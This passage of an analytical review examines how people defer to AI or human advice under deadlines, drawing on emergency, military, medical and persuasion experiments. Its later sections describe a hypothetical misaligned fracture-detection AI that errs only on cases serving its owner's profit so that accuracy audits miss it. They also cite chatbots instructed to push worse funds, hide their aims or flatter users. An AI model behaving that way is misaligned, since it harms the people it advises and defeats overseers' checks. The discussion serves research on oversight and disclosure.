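The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure, which people were more inclined to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. They point out that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This is weak evidence that urgency matters, because the studies also differed in whether people faced a physical robot and real smoke, and the evacuation experiment had no version without an emergency.

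People may follow other humans rather than a robot when they have the choice. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), participants in a simulated emergency could follow a robot or groups of people running toward a different exit, and most followed the crowd. This is the only one of these emergency studies to compare human guidance with a machine's, but it isn't a fair test of the label, because several people running are more persuasive than one person giving advice.

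### Whose decision it feels like

Someone who fears being blamed for a death may also follow advice partly to share the responsibility, even if they aren't convinced the advice is right.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) looked for deference to AI advice under time pressure in 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Acting as drone operators, participants decided whether to attack enemies who might be near civilians, allies or important infrastructure. The right choice was obvious in some scenarios, but in others attacking could kill civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI. They then saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

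| Condition | Average responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds | 70.8 |

Both differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale. The deadline mattered more in the moral dilemmas, where ratings fell from 73.8 to 70.3. Salatino and colleagues report no sign that the AI reduced responsibility more when time was short. A larger reduction would be expected if hurried people handed their decisions to the machine.

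The researchers had predicted that time pressure would make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions. They report that neither the AI nor the time limit affected how often participants attacked. Only the type of scenario made a difference. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases that clearly called for it, 60% of the dilemmas and 2% of the cases that clearly called for restraint.

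The prediction failed, but the attack rate was a poor test of it. An officer who attacks in 60% of dilemmas when deciding alone could start blindly following an AI that recommends attacking in 60% of them, and the attack rate wouldn't change. The paper doesn't report how often participants followed the AI's recommendations. Its test statistics also imply that the analysis of attacks included only about 28 of the 36 participants.

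#### How shared blame could change a decision

Suppose an AI reports a fracture, and the emergency doctor still thinks that "no fracture" is 60% likely to be right. If the two possible mistakes are equally harmful, the doctor should reject the advice. But suppose the doctor wants to minimize blame, and expects that the AI would absorb a share *s* of it if its advice turned out to be wrong. The expected blame is:

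keeping one's own answer: 0.4

following the AI: 0.6 × (1 − *s*)

Following the AI brings less blame whenever *s* is more than a third. The doctor then accepts advice knowing that it is probably wrong.

This would produce a label gap only if the AI absorbed more or less blame than a human adviser, and it's not obvious which would absorb more. A radiologist can explain a decision and take responsibility for it, and a doctor who overrules one may have to justify that to a colleague. But Salatino and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do assign moral responsibility to machines and may be willing to blame them. In a hospital, liability rules would probably matter more than either tendency.

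A deadline would strengthen the effect only if it increased the AI's share of the blame. Having just four seconds is an excuse for wrongly following the AI and for wrongly ignoring it. If the deadline halves the blame for both mistakes, the AI must still absorb a third of the blame before the doctor is better off following it. The lower responsibility ratings under time pressure could therefore reflect a general feeling of having had no real chance to decide, rather than a transfer of responsibility to the machine.

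Feeling less responsible may also be a result of taking advice rather than a reason for it, since participants rated their responsibility after deciding and seeing the result. An experimenter could test whether feeling less responsible leads people to follow advice by telling some participants beforehand that they alone will answer for the outcome and others that the adviser will share the blame, then comparing how often each group follows the same recommendation under each label.

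### An algorithm or a human analyst

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they usually received a second opinion, labeled as coming from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The adviser was right or wrong at random, and participants read either that it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way.

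The label's effect depended on the adviser's stated competence. People changed their answers most often for a fully trained human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they changed them more often for the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people consider even an unfinished algorithm preferable to a human who is still learning. This fits the idea that people use the label to judge the quality of advice when they lack other information. An emergency doctor might likewise prefer a radiologist's advice to an AI's, but choose the AI over a trainee.

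One of the paper's regressions appears to compare the rounds with AI advice to all other rounds, including those without any advice, in which nobody could change an answer. In that regression, people changed their answers 4.5 percentage points more often with AI advice, but the rounds without advice would alone create a difference of about that size even if people treated the AI and the analyst identically.

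#### Faster and harder rounds

In the last five rounds, participants had 7 seconds instead of 10 to identify the aircraft, and more of it was hidden. They changed their answers more often than in earlier rounds, by 3.5 percentage points with the algorithm's advice and 4.1 points with the analyst's. The difference between the two rates (algorithm minus analyst) therefore changed by about −0.6 points. If the two published estimates are treated as independent, the plausible range for this change is about −1.7 to +0.5 points.

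With about 80,000 decisions, this result is far more precise than those of either student thesis that varied the label and the deadline, and it largely rules out the pattern that the claim about deadlines predicts. But the test is indirect. The harder rounds combined a shorter limit with a more obscured picture and always came last, and the limit appears to have applied only to the first identification, not to the response to the advice. The cut from 10 seconds to 7 was also small, so a doctor with two seconds to respond to an AI's reading could still behave differently.

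#### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it too much, and people with none or a lot to be more careful. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, experience with it and exposure to it into a single score. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest scores.

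They compare the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with slight knowledge of a subject to overestimate their grasp of it. The comparison may go too far. Changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right. The published curve also covers only advice from the AI, and without the same curve for the human analyst, we can't tell whether people who know more about AI are more careful with machines or with advice in general. The sample included few real experts, as only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

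Information about whether the algorithm had been fully tested made little difference to people with below-average general trust in AI. People with more trust followed the tested algorithm noticeably more often than the untested one.

### Cadets and the effect of training

Because the original experiment tested members of the public rather than soldiers, Horowitz and Kahn repeated it at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports on 236 cadets who did the same task in 2025, and compares them with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

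| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer, human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed their answer, fully trained adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer, adviser still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

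Neither group responded significantly differently to the AI and the human. The cadets did respond to stated competence, changing their answers almost twice as often for a fully trained adviser, while the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's summary statistics list overall rates of changing answers about twice as high as these, so the comparisons are more useful than the levels.)

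The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The two figures in the table are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

They also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, but the last row of the table probably doesn't measure that. It is supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI's advice differed from the participant's answer. Yet it includes 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, close to the 1,560 and 524 or so that random assignment should have produced for all easier rounds with AI advice. The figures therefore seem to include people who had already given the right answer, received matching advice,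 and kept their answer. Counting those rounds as algorithm aversion makes both groups look far more stubborn than they were.

#### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in military decisions and in working with AI probably helped the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. If they are right, armies could reduce automation bias by teaching people to ask how well an adviser has been tested instead of whether it is a machine.

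Other differences between the two groups could also explain the result. The cadets were much better at recognizing aircraft, while the public sample did barely better than guessing in practice, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by following a second opinion. The cadets also changed their answers less often whoever advised them, so they would accept fewer wrong recommendations even if they were no better at spotting them. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, while the cadets answered in 2025.

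The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But background in AI did not predict fewer errors in that analysis, so knowledge of the technology may not have been what protected the cadets. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, and the volunteers may have been more careful than their classmates. A trial that taught a random half of a class before the experiment and the other half afterward would give a much clearer answer.

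The study also doesn't show whether the cadets keep their advantage under a deadline. They faced the same 7- and 10-second limits as the public, but the comparison of how often each group followed wrong advice covers only the easier rounds. If training works by making people check the wings and tail before accepting a recommendation, they need time to make those checks.

### What happens in real emergencies

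Simulated emergencies differ from real ones in other ways besides the lack of danger. Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task wasn't particularly stressful, did not resemble actual military procedures, and should be repeated with soldiers, police officers and medical staff. Most participants in these studies were also new to both the task and the adviser. People who work with an automated system for years learn how often it's wrong, and they have other sources of information.

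#### Emergency dispatchers

In a randomized trial in Copenhagen, emergency dispatchers did not defer much to machine alerts, even though lives were at risk and time was short. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analyzed emergency calls for signs that someone's heart had stopped. Dispatchers saw an alert in about half of the suspected cases, chosen at random. They could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a doctor.

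Among 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected, dispatchers recognized 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they were no faster with the alert. If they had acted on every alert, they would have caught all 22 arrests they missed in the group with alerts and recognized the rest about 20 seconds sooner.

About 82% of the alerts were false alarms, which gave dispatchers a reason to trust the caller's words over the screen, so it would be unfair to call this irrational algorithm aversion. Still, acting on every alert might well have been worthwhile. According to Blomberg and colleagues, doing so in both groups would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each arrest. That would have increased the number of ambulances sent out by only 2.7%. The trial had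 no alerts from a human colleague, and its main comparison left out the false alarms, so it can't show how often dispatchers followed the machine when it was wrong.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with doctors reading pathology images, time pressure did not make automation bias, or following wrong AI advice, more common. The researchers infer that it made the resulting errors more severe, because performance fell further than hurrying alone would explain.

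#### Pilots with seconds to react

When another aircraft comes too close, a collision-avoidance system called TCAS tells airline pilots to climb, descend or adjust their vertical speed, and they have seconds to respond. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours to check whether pilots complied. They classified only 38% of the instructions as followed, and 58% as either not followed or flown the opposite way.

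Pilots did better with instructions that had been active for 12 seconds, but still flew almost a third of them incorrectly. They did worst on simple orders to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with these never exceeded 30%, however long they lasted, and that up to 22% of reactions were in the wrong direction.

Much of this noncompliance may be slow or weak flying rather than distrust. About half of pilots given a "climb" or "descend" order did not reach the required vertical speed, and a pilot who climbs too gently might still believe they have obeyed. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of instructions. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a summary of that survey, lists the most common reason, in 45% of those cases, as having seen the other aircraft, which means the pilots preferred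 their own evidence to the machine's. The radar study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, did not examine pilots' reasons.

The evacuation volunteers had no such evidence. They were in an unfamiliar building full of smoke, and the robot was the only guide in sight apart from the exit signs. Such differences may explain why the volunteers followed a bad machine while the pilots often failed to follow a good one. If so, the laboratory results should apply best to real emergencies in which an untrained person has no other guidance.

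The pilots' survey also supports training, but with the opposite aim from the West Point study, where cadets needed to resist bad advice. Regular simulator sessions with realistic, unannounced scenarios made pilots less likely to ignore the system. Because pilots need to obey good advice before they have time to evaluate it, teaching them only skepticism would be dangerous.

#### Military accidents

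In air defense accidents, crews with very little time to decide have both accepted a machine's errors and overruled its correct answer. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile systems wrongly identified friendly aircraft as threats, and crews used to relying on the automatic settings did not intervene. Three people died. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead.

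Newer systems are also changing how much time people have to decide. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the US military used AI in its war against Iran to give commanders information for targeting decisions within minutes instead of hours or days. They think early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggests targets, were probably wrong that operators had only seconds to approve a strike, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders chose to accept. An officer with several minutes is in a very different position from a pilot or a missile crew and could use that time to check the recommendation, provided the military doesn't use the time saved to approve more targets.

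## When the adviser is wrong or has aims of its own

Extra deference under a deadline helps or harms, depending on the quality of the advice. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a wrist is broken, a short formula gives the size of the effect. It also shows how an adviser that is usually right can do serious damage in a few cases, even while the people who follow it become more accurate on average. This is the main worry about a misaligned AI adviser, meaning one whose advice serves aims other than those of the person advised.

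### What following advice costs

Suppose a doctor working alone is right with probability *p*, and an adviser is right with probability *q*. When the two disagree, the doctor switches to the adviser's answer with probability *s*, the switching rate. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, and that the doctor switches equally often whether the first answer was right or wrong. The final answer can then be right in three ways:

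- Both are right from the start, with probability *pq*.
- The doctor is right, the adviser is wrong, and the doctor doesn't switch, with probability *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).
- The doctor is wrong, the adviser is right, and the doctor switches, with probability (1 − *p*)*qs*.

These add up to:

final accuracy = *p* + *s*(*q* − *p*)

Following advice helps if the adviser is more accurate than the doctor and hurts if it is less accurate. The switching rate determines how much it helps or hurts.

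Take a doctor who is right 70% of the time alone, and a deadline that raises the switching rate from 0.4 to 0.6. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the doctor's final accuracy rises from 0.78 to 0.82. If the adviser is no better than a coin toss, like the robot in the drone experiments of Holbrook and colleagues, it falls from 0.62 to 0.58. If the adviser is right only 20% of the time, it falls from 0.50 to 0.40. (A doctor who knew about that last adviser's record could do the opposite of whatever it recommended and be right 80% of the time, so the harm comes from not knowing.)

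A deadline probably makes the doctor's own judgment worse too. This table shows what happens if *p* falls from 0.70 to 0.60, with and without the extra switching.

| Adviser's accuracy | No deadline | Only switching rises | Only own accuracy falls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

With the good adviser, the extra switching lets the hurried doctor do as well as an unhurried one, but with the worst adviser it adds to the loss from hurrying. The deadline widens the gap in final accuracy between having the best adviser and the worst from 28 percentage points to 42, so the choice of adviser matters more when people are in a hurry.

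A deadline can also make a mediocre adviser worth following. An adviser that is right 65% of the time is less accurate than the unhurried doctor but more accurate than the hurried one, so deferring to it more improves decisions under time pressure and worsens them otherwise.

The formula also gives the label gap's effect on accuracy. Suppose hurried doctors switch to advice labeled "AI" 60% of the time and to the same advice labeled "human expert" 50% of the time. If their own accuracy is 60%, the AI label raises accuracy by 3 percentage points when the advice is right 90% of the time and lowers it by 4 points when the advice is right 20% of the time. Switching to the bad advice 60% of the time lowers accuracy by 24 points compared with ignoring it. How much people defer to any adviser therefore matters much more than a slight preference for machine advice.

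### When people can tell good advice from bad

The formula does not require the doctor and the adviser to make independent mistakes, because if they tend to go wrong on the same cases, helpful and harmful switches become rarer by the same amount. The assumption that people switch equally often when right and when wrong matters much more, and it was far from true in one recent experiment.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In one part of the experiment, participants answered first and saw the AI's prediction only if it contradicted them. They changed their answer in 43.6% of those disagreements.

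The published figures imply that participants switched about 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong. Their first answers were right about 88.3% of the time. If they had switched at a single rate of 43.6% whether the AI was right or wrong, the formula predicts a final accuracy of 90.1%. They reached 93.2%, slightly better than the AI alone, and the three points above the prediction came from switching more often when the advice was right.

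A deadline could take those points away without changing how often people switch. In the face-matching study by Hua and colleagues, people who had guessed switched about as often to wrong advice as to right advice. An experimenter who reports only the overall switching rate would miss this harm. Kokje and colleagues did not set a deadline, so it isn't known how much of their participants' judgment would remain under time pressure.

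If advice appears only when the AI disagrees with a person's first answer, the person gets no warning when both make the same mistake. Participants' first answers were wrong on 25.6% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, compared with 10.6% of the pairs it got right. These shared mistakes made up 1.9% of all decisions, while cases where participants saw wrong advice and gave in to it made up 0.9%. When the AI was wrong, participants did better if its prediction had been on the screen from the start, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

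If a doctor makes a mistake that happens to serve a misaligned adviser's aims, the adviser only has to agree with the doctor to benefit from it.

### An adviser that is usually right

The examples so far treat an adviser as equally accurate in every case. A misaligned adviser could be accurate except in cases that affect its aims.

Suppose a company sells fracture-detection software and also earns money from follow-up scans. Out of every 1,000 X-rays, the software falsely reports a fracture in 20 patients whose insurance pays well for a scan. On the other 980 it is right 90% of the time. Its average accuracy is:

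0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.882

An honest program that is right on 90% of all X-rays would score only 1.8 points higher. A hospital that tests the software on 500 random X-rays would get an estimate with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily miss the difference. It would need about 2,300 X-rays for an 80% chance of detecting it, even if it knew what an honest program would score. The company could also hide the loss by making the software slightly more accurate on ordinary X-rays. If it were right on 92% of those, its average would be 90.2%, and a hospital choosing by average accuracy would prefer it to the honest program.

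The hurried doctor now uses this software, with *p* still at 0.70 and *s* again rising from 0.4 to 0.6.

| X-rays | Accuracy without a deadline | Accuracy with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary | 78% | 82% |
| 20 targeted | 42% | 28% |
| All 1,000 | 77.3% | 80.9% |

The doctor's accuracy on the targeted patients falls by a third, but overall accuracy rises. The doctor makes about 39 fewer ordinary mistakes for every 2.8 additional mistakes on targeted patients, so a manager who watched the average would in a sense be right to conclude that the deadline and the software both help. This does more harm than good only if a targeted mistake is more than 14 times as harmful as an ordinary one, which is probably not true of an unnecessary scan but might be true of a missile fired at the wrong aircraft.

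A good record can also lead people to defer to an adviser later. In earlier face-matching research that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants who learned after each pair whether they had been right relied on the AI more after repeated correct advice. This is sensible if the adviser's mistakes are random, but it leaves people exposed to an adviser with non-random mistakes.

A hospital could do better by submitting the same X-ray twice with different insurance details and checking whether the answer changes, but someone has to suspect the right motive first.

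### Bad advice and self-interested advice

Several experiments have used advisers that gave bad advice or served someone else's interests, but none has used an adviser as selective as the invented fracture software.

In the lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 545 people read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants picked the one they believed, saw an AI's pick, and chose which answer to submit. The AI was right on 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, and only some participants knew its accuracy. Those who didn't know expected it to be right about 60% of the time on average, regardless of their AI's actual accuracy.

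With the 20% adviser and no information about its quality, participants switched to the AI's answer on 22% of transcripts, and their accuracy fell from about 31% to 26%. Those who knew its quality switched on 14%, and their accuracy stayed at about 25%. With the 60% adviser, accuracy rose by about 10 points whether or not people knew how good it was.

The benefit of disclosure is a little uncertain because both groups with the 20% adviser ended up about equally accurate. The informed group avoided a loss, but it also started out less accurate, so it had less accuracy to lose. The formula works for this three-way choice too, since switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. It implies that a person who is right 25% of the time loses very little accuracy by following an adviser who is right 20% of the time. The drop in switching is better evidence that people used the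 information, but informed participants still switched to the AI's answer on one transcript in seven, although random guessing would have been right more often than the AI.

Disclosing the fracture software's average accuracy would not protect the targeted patients. A notice that the software is right 88% of the time would be true, but it would encourage doctors to follow the software's advice for those patients too.

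#### A chatbot that works for the bank

An experiment at the University of Bayreuth comes closest to testing an AI adviser with aims of its own. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. For any given amount invested, one fund paid more than the other whatever the market did, but working out which one took some arithmetic.

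Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. Those in the advice groups first discussed the choice with a chatbot or a human adviser, who had instructions or a cash incentive to promote a randomly selected fund. The table shows how many of them then chose the better one.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
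| Chatbot provided by a bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Human working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Assuming the advice pushed nobody toward the opposite choice, the chatbot with no stated owner changed the choices of about 65% of the people who would otherwise have chosen badly and 46% of those who would have chosen well. People therefore resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice, but not nearly enough to protect themselves. Bad advice also misled people who could have chosen correctly on their own. Among people who had invested enough to make the fund with the lower management fee the better one, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the other fund.

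A test of the model's ability would not have revealed the problem, because the same model picked the better fund 99% of the time when asked neutrally about 1,000 randomly drawn investments. It gave bad advice because of its instructions, and only a check of those instructions, or of its advice to customers, could have caught that. Customer complaints might not have helped much, since people rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5 when the chatbot with no stated owner had promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it had promoted the better one.

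People who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice, but this made no detectable difference. Greubel and colleagues conclude that disclosing a conflict of interest may offer little protection, and they cite another experiment in which labeling products as sponsored did not significantly weaken a chatbot's influence. However, the investors did not know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they could not tell whether to discount the advice or take it.

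The chatbots were more persuasive than the humans without financial training, for both good and bad advice. Their advantage over the professionals was small and only weakly significant for good advice, and not significant for bad advice. The experiment doesn't measure a label gap, because the humans and the chatbots wrote different messages. It also had no deadline, although investors most often sent only one message, so the persuasion didn't require a long conversation.

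### What a label does to an argument

When advice comes with an argument and people have time to read it, an AI label seems to change its influence very little. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100.

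The AI label reduced the shift by an estimated 1 point compared with the human label and made almost no difference compared with no label, and neither result was significant. The 95% interval for the comparison with the human label runs from a reduction of 2.9 points to an increase of 0.8. The AI label might therefore reduce a message's effect by as much as a third, but it clearly doesn't cancel it. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

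People can distrust an AI and still be persuaded by it. In the two survey studies in *Dissociated Responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024), participants considered whether a prisoner should get parole or whether a court should accept an insanity plea, then read an argument from either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor". In the first study, with 196 people, the arguments moved opinions by 5 to 9 points out of 100, with no detectable difference between the two advisers. Participants still approved of the AI less, by 8 to 10 points.

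The second study set the human adviser against the AI on the same case. Its 211 participants trusted the AI less, especially on moral qualities such as sincerity (2.54 for the AI, 3.48 for the human), but the two were about equally persuasive. In the first study, approval of the adviser was also unrelated to how much people changed their minds. Surveys that find low trust in AI are therefore poor evidence that people would resist an AI with bad aims.

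Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more receptive to an opposing political view, and more willing to share it, when they thought it came from an AI. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI label makes people wary. It doesn't contradict the results on persuasion, because people can be willing to listen to a view without changing their minds.

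#### Warnings and stated aims

Warning people that a chatbot may wrongly agree with them can lower their trust in it without reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A banner that also warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but did not significantly change how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

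The warning may still have had a small effect. The 95% intervals for people's belief that they were in the right include reductions of up to 0.2 standard deviations, more than the smallest effect the researchers had set as worth caring about. The experiment also can't show how much influence the warning could have removed, because everyone talked to the same flattering chatbot.

Disclosing exactly what the AI has been instructed to do works better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no disclosure, some saw the European Union's label for AI-generated content, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position to argue for and an order to hide its purpose.

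| Disclosure | Average shift toward the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed because 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, already knew that they had talked to an AI. They had not known its aim, and telling them cut the shift in half.

Participants in this experiment knew which way the chatbot would push, whereas the investors in Bayreuth knew only that a bank had some interest, and the people discussing their conflicts had only a general warning. Knowing the direction may allow people to discount the advice. The three experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. A good test would offer the Bayreuth investors the same chatbot but name the bank's preferred fund. Even with the fullest disclosure, half of the persuasion remained. Disclosure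 also works only if somebody knows the AI's aim and reports it honestly, which is uncertain when the adviser is misaligned.

### Arguments need time and labels do not

A deadline should weaken persuasion by argument more than deference to a label, because people need time to read an argument but can take in the word "AI" at a glance. If a doctor has ten minutes to read the software's explanation for flagging a fracture, the explanation can be the main influence and the label may hardly matter. If the doctor has ten seconds, there is time to read only the recommendation and the label.

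Labels made a clear difference in the experiments by Logg and colleagues, where participants got a bare number and could evaluate only its source. Labels may have made so little difference to persuasion because readers of the policy messages had a whole argument to judge. Another possible explanation is that the human label on those messages named an expert, and an expert label often removes the machine's advantage. An experimenter could test these explanations by showing the same labeled messages for five seconds or for as long as people wanted. If a label matters mainly when people can't read the argument, the difference between labels should appear only in the five-second version.

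#### How persuasive AI is when people have time

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved people's views on British policy issues further than every human group tested. On a 100-point scale, it moved them 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. In a separate test with real money, people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a comparison group, while people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

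None of this tests the effect of a deadline or a label. The conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not learn whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI's advantage came from its messages, and apparently from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then.

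That suggests a deadline could also favor machines in another way. In three minutes, a debater writing at that speed could produce about 100 words, while the AI could supply as much as the other person could read. The AI would then win more often because it presented more of its case, even if people had no preference for its label. A shorter limit would remove this advantage, since nobody can read 294 words in ten seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down without shortening the time people had, so the idea remains untested.

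People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People had 14 minutes to catch false claims, and they are unlikely to do better with only one.

#### How rarely the opportunity arises

In ordinary use, an AI that hides its aims may get few chances to pursue them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, it argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved a different group by 0.36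 standard deviations. The researchers translated these effects into shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in votes on a basic income proposal.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up a basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, 40% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot never saw it mention the policy. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for them. That is only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so the passing remarks were evidently also less persuasive when people did see them.

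The result is reassuring about chatbots that try to bring politics into a conversation about dinner, but less so about advisers. A doctor who consults fracture software is already asking about the subject on which its aims might matter, so the software doesn't need to change the subject. Velez and colleagues also did not vary how much time people had, and nobody in the experiment was under pressure to decide anything.

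### From these experiments to misaligned advisers

The case for worrying about hurried people and misaligned advisers runs through several steps, and the evidence gets thinner along the way.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People follow bad AI advice when they don't know its quality | Measured | *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* |
| People follow an AI that has instructions to act against their interests | Measured | Greubel and colleagues |
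| People accept more wrong AI advice under time pressure | Measured in some tasks, with random errors | Swaroop and colleagues |
| People accept more advice from an AI with hidden aims under time pressure | Inferred | No direct test |
| A deadline makes people prefer that AI to a human with the same aims | Inferred | No direct test |
| An accuracy check misses an AI that is wrong only where it matters to its aims | Follows from arithmetic | The invented fracture software |
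| An AI would choose those cases by itself | Inferred | No direct test |

A doctor who has no time to check an X-ray can't distinguish an adviser's honest mistake from a deliberate one, so both should get through about equally often. Deliberate errors could get through more often, because random errors are sometimes absurd enough for a person to reject in a few seconds, while a capable adviser could give false reports only on ambiguous images.

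The last step in the table is the most uncertain. In every experiment here, people gave the AI its aim through written instructions, and it pursued that aim with each person it was assigned to persuade. An AI that acquired an aim during training might pursue it less consistently and so be less effective, or more selectively and so be harder to catch. Experiments on human deference can show how such an AI would affect people, but not which way it would behave.

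The preference for advice labeled as machine-generated is the least important part of this argument. It would matter more if a hospital had to choose between an AI and a radiologist, or if the two disagreed and the doctor had ten seconds to pick one.

### What the law requires of AI labels

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Greubel and colleagues note that people must know this by their first interaction, and that the duty doesn't apply where it is obvious that the system is an AI. Article 50 doesn't require companies to say whose interests the system serves.

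A bare AI label would probably protect very few people from bad advice. Almost everyone in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr already knew they were talking to an AI, and the label didn't reduce the AI's influence. Gallegos and colleagues found no benefit even where people couldn't tell, which is where a label could matter more. Among readers who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. Overall, the opinions of these unlabeled readers moved about as much as those of readers who saw the AI label. Labels may still be worth having for other reasons, such as letting people decide whether to talk to a machine.

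Labeling a bare recommendation as machine-generated could backfire. Logg and colleagues found that people gave the same number more weight under an algorithm's name than under a person's. If a deadline strengthens that preference, a compulsory AI tag would increase deference most when people have the least time to check. But the law's effect depends on how people respond to an AI tag compared with no tag, and people who see no tag may assume that a machine is involved anyway.

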